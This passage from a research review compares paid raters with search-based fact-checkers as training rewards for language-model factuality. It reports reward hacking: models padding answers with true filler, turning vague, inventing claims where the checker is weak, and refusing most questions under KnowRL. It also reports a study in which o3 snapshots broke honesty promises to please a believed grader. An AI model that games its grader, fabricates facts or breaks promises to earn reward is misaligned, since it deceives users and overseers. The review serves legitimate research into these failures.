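A randomised experiment supports the causal reading. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people on Prolific asked a chatbot any questions they liked and rated their trust in each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though valid ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, which fits poorly with the preference for more citations in Search Arena. Participants checked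 the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%).

It is still unclear whether training on such preferences makes models invent sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models at several stages of training on 900 questions, a third of which had no real source to cite. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 48 points more in models with further training than in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Adding three more models reduced this difference to 41.5 points.

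Naboulsi also built an automatic scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed the reward during training.

### What people add

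Raters probably share fewer of the trained model's mistakes than a program built on a language model does, as tests by Shi and colleagues suggest. This matters more in training than in scoring, because a judge that shares the model's mistakes will accept the errors the model already tends to make, and training will never correct them.

People who read the whole answer can also notice problems that a search for each claim misses, such as a biography that mixes up two people with the same name or leaves out the main point.

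Even ordinary preferences carry some information about truth. In the new run by Chandna and colleagues, the reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where voters don't have to check facts, yet it still raised accuracy by 23 points once it was given the passage. People seem to favour correct answers, on average, when they can see the evidence.

### Votes, claim lists and tests

A majority vote reduces random mistakes but amplifies shared ones. In the invented example, five raters who catch errors equally and judge independently would pick the more accurate answer 73% of the time by majority, up from 63% for a single rater. Five raters who lean toward the confident answer would pick it 86% of the time, up from 72%, even though it is less accurate.

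Both experiments with raters suggest that many of them share the leaning. Hosking and colleagues already combined several raters' labels for each text. In Wen and colleagues' study, 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a majority vote would probably not have helped.

Majority voting can also miss errors that are hard to find. If each of three raters independently notices an error 30% of the time, a majority will reject the claim only 22% of the time. Accepting the verdict of any rater who finds evidence, much as Niwa and colleagues did, would catch 66% of these errors but would also produce more false alarms.

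The result of a vote also depends on who votes. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Questions of fact leave less room for opinion than questions of harm, so the effect on fact-checking may be smaller.

Rating each claim separately fixes a different problem, which is that facts count for too little in an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters had to look for specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. A list of claims might also remove some of the tone, because "Elin Varga won the Holm Medal in 1938" reads the same whether or not the answer said "undoubtedly", but none of these studies tested that. Asking about facts isn't enough, since the crowd workers who trusted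 the authoritative texts had been explicitly told to check the facts. A claim list also doesn't give raters more time or make them open the links.

Qualification tests screen out careless people. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 freelancers they had hired and ten of the 20 students, including freelancers who agreed blindly with the model. They also paid freelancers twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, but the people who remained were still misled. Hosking and colleagues' raters were attentive too, giving a lower score to an answer meant for a different question over 97% of the time.

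Raters take the test before the model is trained, and training changes the errors they have to catch. It would make sense to test them again on the trained model's answers, using claims whose verdicts are already known. If their accuracy drops, part of the model's apparent improvement isn't real.

Shapira and colleagues suggest correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a user's false belief. The same method could apply to tone. In the example, a penalty of 0.94, the whole reward gap between the two answers, would keep the share of confident answers at 20%. But this requires reliably detecting an unjustifiably confident tone, and a model may learn to get around the detector. Penalizing all confident answers would also discourage the model from stating true claims plainly.

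## What does a model learn when a search-based checker supplies the reward?

A search-based checker should be less swayed by an answer's tone than a paid rater, because most versions judge only a list of the answer's claims. It is also fast enough to judge tens of thousands of answers. Models trained on its verdicts often make fewer unsupported claims, at least as measured by a similar checker. They also learn other ways to raise the score, such as writing less, being vague or straying from the question.

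### From verdicts to preference pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, described a method that needs no human judgements. For biographies it had four steps:

1. A small Llama model wrote ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people.
2. FActScore's program split each biography into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The share that passed became the biography's score.
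3. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so there were about 13,300 pairs in all, minus ties.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusted the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO learns from the pairs themselves, so nobody has to build a reward model first.

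A second version used no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and had a Llama model answer it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that gave the most common answer. The table shows the results for Llama 2, counted with FActScore's method.

| Training of the Llama 2 model | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
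|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| People's general preferences (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Pairs scored by a model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

Training on pairs of answers scored against Wikipedia produced more correct facts and fewer wrong ones than training on example answers alone. On medical questions the share of correct facts rose less, from 64% to 78%. The writing also became flatter, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

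### What F1@K adds to precision

Since a model can raise its precision by writing less, many later studies use F1@K, which also counts detail. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for detail. If S of an answer's T claims pass, then:

precision = S / T

recall@K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

When K = 20, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.67. An answer with 30 claims, of which 24 are supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1.0, so its F1@K is 0.89. The longer answer scores higher on F1@K despite its lower precision and six unsupported claims.

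F1@K also rewards guessing. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, its score is 2S / (T + K). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of passing is more than half the current score. The short answer, which scores 0.67, would gain on average from a claim with only a 34% chance of passing. If the reward is precision, an extra claim helps only if its chance of passing exceeds the answer's current precision. The same is true of F1@K once an answer has K supported claims.

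Much therefore depends on K, which is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that changing the group moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

### Signals for single sentences

Huang and Chen set K at 100 to train their models. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer rather than pairs of answers. They labeled an answer good if its F1@100 was above 0.75. They also applied KTO to individual sentences, labeling a sentence bad if any claim in it failed, and gave the sentence-level training twice the weight of the answer-level training.

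They repeated the process three times, using new answers from the updated model each time. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, reached an F1@100 of 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three. Without the sentence labels, it reached 73.1 after one round. Without general preference data mixed in, it reached 61.3 and often repeated itself.

This table shows the full method's results for two models. The counts of supported and unsupported claims are estimates from the published averages.

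| | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B before | 66.8 | 77.4% | 52 | 15 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2B after | 135.1 | 79.6% | 108 | 28 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 8B before | 121.5 | 71.9% | 87 | 34 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B after | 132.6 | 78.5% | 104 | 29 | 87.3 |

Gemma gained 25 points mainly by writing twice as much, which also almost doubled the number of unsupported claims in its answers. F1@100 encourages this in a model that starts with about 52 supported claims per answer. Llama 3 started close to 100 supported claims and improved more usefully, making more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The test questions asked for as many details as possible, so longer answers may have been welcome. Gemma's score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, also rose from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10.

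The preferred answer in a preference pair may contain false sentences, and training on the pair makes the model more likely to produce those too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with this by training only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### The score as a live reward

As a model changes during training, answers it wrote beforehand become less typical of what it writes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring each new answer as the model writes it, which requires a fast checker. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. In the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors. A small Llama model wrote four answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above their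 average.

The reward had three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part of the reward is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and usefulness. The judge was the untrained Llama model, which compared each answer with one of its own. To see what each part did, the Meta team trained models with different combinations of the parts and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the untrained model's. The figures are averages over six sets of questions.

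| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | GPT-4o preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

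The second combination has the best precision but the least useful answers. It raised precision and detail by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, offered information on immigration law, and then listed many correct facts on that subject. A checker that scores only the claims would rate this answer highly.

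Adding the relevance judge fixed most of this and lowered precision by less than two points. DPO with the same checker reached a similar precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o chose the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A language model compared the whole answer, rather than individual claims, with passages from web pages. The reward was 0 if anything in the answer contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise. The team compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The last column is Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges how well answers follow instructions.

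| Reward | Wrong claims in biographies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| A language model's rating of overall quality | 80.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 45.8% | 53.9 |

With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped incorrect claims. The reward for overall quality made biographies slightly less accurate, which suggests that a general judge can't replace a fact-checker.

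The binary reward still favors short answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of contradicting a source, an answer with 10 claims gets the reward 82% of the time and one with 30 claims gets it 55% of the time, so with this reward alone the model never gains by adding a claim. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the answers detailed. When the team weakened this penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

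The two answers from the F1@K example show how differently these rewards treat the same text:

| Reward | 10 claims, all supported | 30 claims, 24 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1@20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| FactAlign's label (F1@100 above 0.75) | Bad (0.18) | Bad (0.37) |
| Meta's reward, precision part only | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Meta's reward with a high weight on detail (λ = 0.1) | 1.15 | 1.10 |
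| No contradiction found | 1 | 0 if a source contradicts any claim |

The long answer doesn't score higher even with the high weight on detail. At the weight Meta used for relevance (μ = 0.1), it would win by 1.20 to 1.15 if the judge preferred it, but not the short answer, to the untrained model's answer.

### What wrong verdicts teach

These rewards assume that the checker is right. Search-based checkers often accept false claims, and they reject true ones when the search finds nothing. Both errors change what it pays to write. Suppose a model could add any of three claims to an answer, with these invented probabilities:

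| Claim | Really true | Checker finds support | Checker finds a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-documented fact that adds little | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| A detail that only a local newspaper reported | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| A plausible invention about an obscure person | 10% | 45% | 5% |

If the reward is precision and the answer is already at 80%, only the well-documented fact raises the expected score. The invented claim lowers it, and the true detail lowers it more. With F1@K at 0.67, a claim needs a 34% chance of passing to raise the expected score, which the invented claim has and the true detail doesn't. Over many rounds, a model would learn to produce more well-known trivia and sometimes to make things up where the checker is weak.

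The 45% is plausible, since VeriScore and SAFE passed half or more of the unsupported claims in the *EAVer* tests. Wrong rejections are common too. In the hand-labelled sample from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, about a third of VeriScore's rejections were wrong.

A reward based on contradictions doesn't penalize the newspaper detail, but it barely penalizes the invention either, because few sources mention obscure people. Tong Chen's team may not have run into this problem much, since they discarded every training question for which they found fewer than three relevant pages.

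There is good evidence that models drift towards safe statements. Meta's experiment produced general facts, and Tong Chen and colleagues found that training on VeriScore made answers vaguer and more superficial. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that no source contradicted, the model gave correct but less relevant statements.

When a model has to answer from documents it receives, its safest claim is a sentence copied from one of them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats such copying as a way of cheating the reward, and gives no credit for copied sentences or for sentences that are true whatever the documents contain.

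It is less clear whether training makes models abandon true but obscure facts. The number of correct claims in the binary-reward biographies stayed steady, which suggests that little was lost, but the people in them were mostly well documented. Models could also have replaced hard-to-find facts with easy-to-find ones without changing the total.

### Outside tests of the gains

Independent attempts to repeat these results have been disappointing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained one small Llama model with five published methods, including FactAlign and Meta's reward, and none clearly beat the untrained model. On biographies, precision fell from 35.1% to 34.2% after training with Meta's reward. F1@K rose from 0.370 to 0.383, but the only statistically significant gain was 0.017, on a version of F1@K that left out irrelevant claims.

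This is weak evidence against Meta's method, because the researchers ran only about a tenth of the original training steps and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. For FactAlign, they could also test the version of Llama 3 that the original team had trained. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than Llama 3 without that training, but its F1@100 was only 2.7 points higher, compared with the 7.3-point gain Huang and Chen had reported. The two tests used different sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap.

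The same study looked for filler, meaning true claims that don't answer the question. Meta's reward rises with the amount of filler, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on that reward contained some. That was the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write at length, so the shortened training run doesn't show the model responding to the incentive. The filler figures are also probably too high, because the program was right about only 55% of the claims it had called irrelevant in the hand-labelled sample.

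KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives enough reward for declining that a model can learn to refuse nearly every question. A correct short answer scores 2 points, declining scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining is better whenever p is below two-thirds. Several of the researchers' training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. On a set of 500 hard questions, the original team's training raised accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7% of the questions answered. But the trained model declined 93% of the set, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

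In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the two live rewards on several models and measured the results with VeriScore's F1@K.

| Average F1@K on five question sets | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

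Llama 3.1 gained more than six points from either reward, while the two smaller Qwen models gained nothing. Tong Chen's team had reported large drops in wrong claims for those same Qwen models. The two results could both be right if the Qwen models' answers became more precise but less detailed, since F1@K counts both precision and detail.

Luo and colleagues compared these rewards with their own method, which did better on every model. It uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trains the model to write its answer from the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1. But VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, so a model that had learned which errors VeriScore misses would also score higher.

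### Does the checker still agree with people?

The simplest test for this problem is to have people judge answers from before and after training. Tian and colleagues did this by having Prolific raters count the facts and errors in each answer using a Wikipedia article.

| Share of facts correct | Raters, before and after | FActScore, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58% → 85% | 67% → 92% |
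| Medical answers | 66% → 84% | 53% → 81% |

For biographies, the gain was 26 points by the raters' scores and 25 by the program's. For medical answers, it was 18 points by the raters' scores and 27 by the program's. One possible reason for this gap is that the model partly learned to score well with the program rather than to be accurate, although the raters may also have counted facts differently. Either way, the raters saw most of the improvement. But both the raters and the program used Wikipedia, so this test can't reveal errors that both would miss.

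Later studies have done less human checking. The Meta team had no people check its results, citing the cost of about $4 per answer. It used a different version of VeriScore for the final scores, but the two versions follow the same steps and probably make many of the same mistakes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested a checker that intervened while a model was writing. When VeriScore rejected a sentence, their system deleted it and had the model rewrite it with the correct facts in a kind of short-term memory. On biographies, the system's F1@K was 49.7, compared with 37.1 for a plain Llama model. Six people also judged sentences from this system and from a simpler one that only looked up background passages. Their agreement with VeriScore (kappa) was 0.65 for the new system and 0.61 for the simpler one.

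Mingda Chen and colleagues concluded that the improvement was real. However, only 95 judgements counted, or roughly 50 per system, so each kappa could easily be off by 0.2. The model's weights also never changed, so it could not adapt to the checker over thousands of rounds, and the result shows little about what happens in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did study training against a checker, though on a related task. A grader checked each medical or scientific answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models provided reference judgments. One model trained with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and another trained with a strong grader that agreed on 92%. With the strong grader, the training score and the panel's score rose together. With the weak grader, the two scores diverged and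 the model stopped improving early.

People agreed with OpenAI's fact-checking grader on 75% of claims and with SAFE on 72%. Those figures are closer to the weak grader's than to the strong one's. The comparison is loose, since people were wrong in some of those disagreements, but it suggests that a checker good enough for ranking models may not be good enough for training them.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

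A model can exploit a checker without knowing it exists, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A different problem arises when a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can make this behavior more common.

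Researchers took snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

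| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In 14 coding tests, the later snapshots also followed the grader's supposed programming style preferences more often, and sided with the grader over users and developers. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training an open OpenAI model to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

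None of these tasks involved fact-checking, so it's unclear whether a VeriScore reward would have the same effect. If it did, the model might be careful only about claims it expects a search to settle. The same method could test this by having one copy of a model read documents describing a checker that can open paywalled journals, while another copy reads that the checker sees only search snippets. If the second copy invented more journal findings, the model's honesty would depend on which checker it had read about. A higher average precision wouldn't reveal this, because the checker couldn't refute the invented findings.

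### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies shows whether people or programs give the better training signal. Tian and colleagues come closest, because their models made far fewer errors than Llama-2-Chat. But the people whose preferences shaped Llama-2-Chat judged answers in general rather than checking facts, and Tian and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of questions used in the test.

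A fair experiment would start from one model and one set of sampled answers. Paid raters and a search-based checker would judge the same claims with access to the same web, and each set of verdicts would be used to train a separate copy of the model by the same method. Judges who had no part in producing either signal, preferably domain experts, would then compare the two copies without knowing which was which. They would need to count true claims as well as false ones and judge whether the answers were useful, and the test questions would need to include obscure subjects. Several training runs per signal would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

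It would also help to have each judge examine both trained models. If raters find few errors in the model trained on their verdicts but experts find many, the model has learned to make errors that the raters miss. The same test works for the checker.

Paying people to check the 2,960 biographies that Tian and colleagues used for training wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. At the 2023 freelancers' price of $4 each, one verdict per claim would cost about $12,000. Live training would be harder. Meta's run needed roughly 16,000 answers, which would cost about $64,000 to check at the same price. The checking would take 2,400 hours at nine minutes per answer, the time Tian and colleagues give for a biography, and the model would have to wait for the raters' verdicts after every step.
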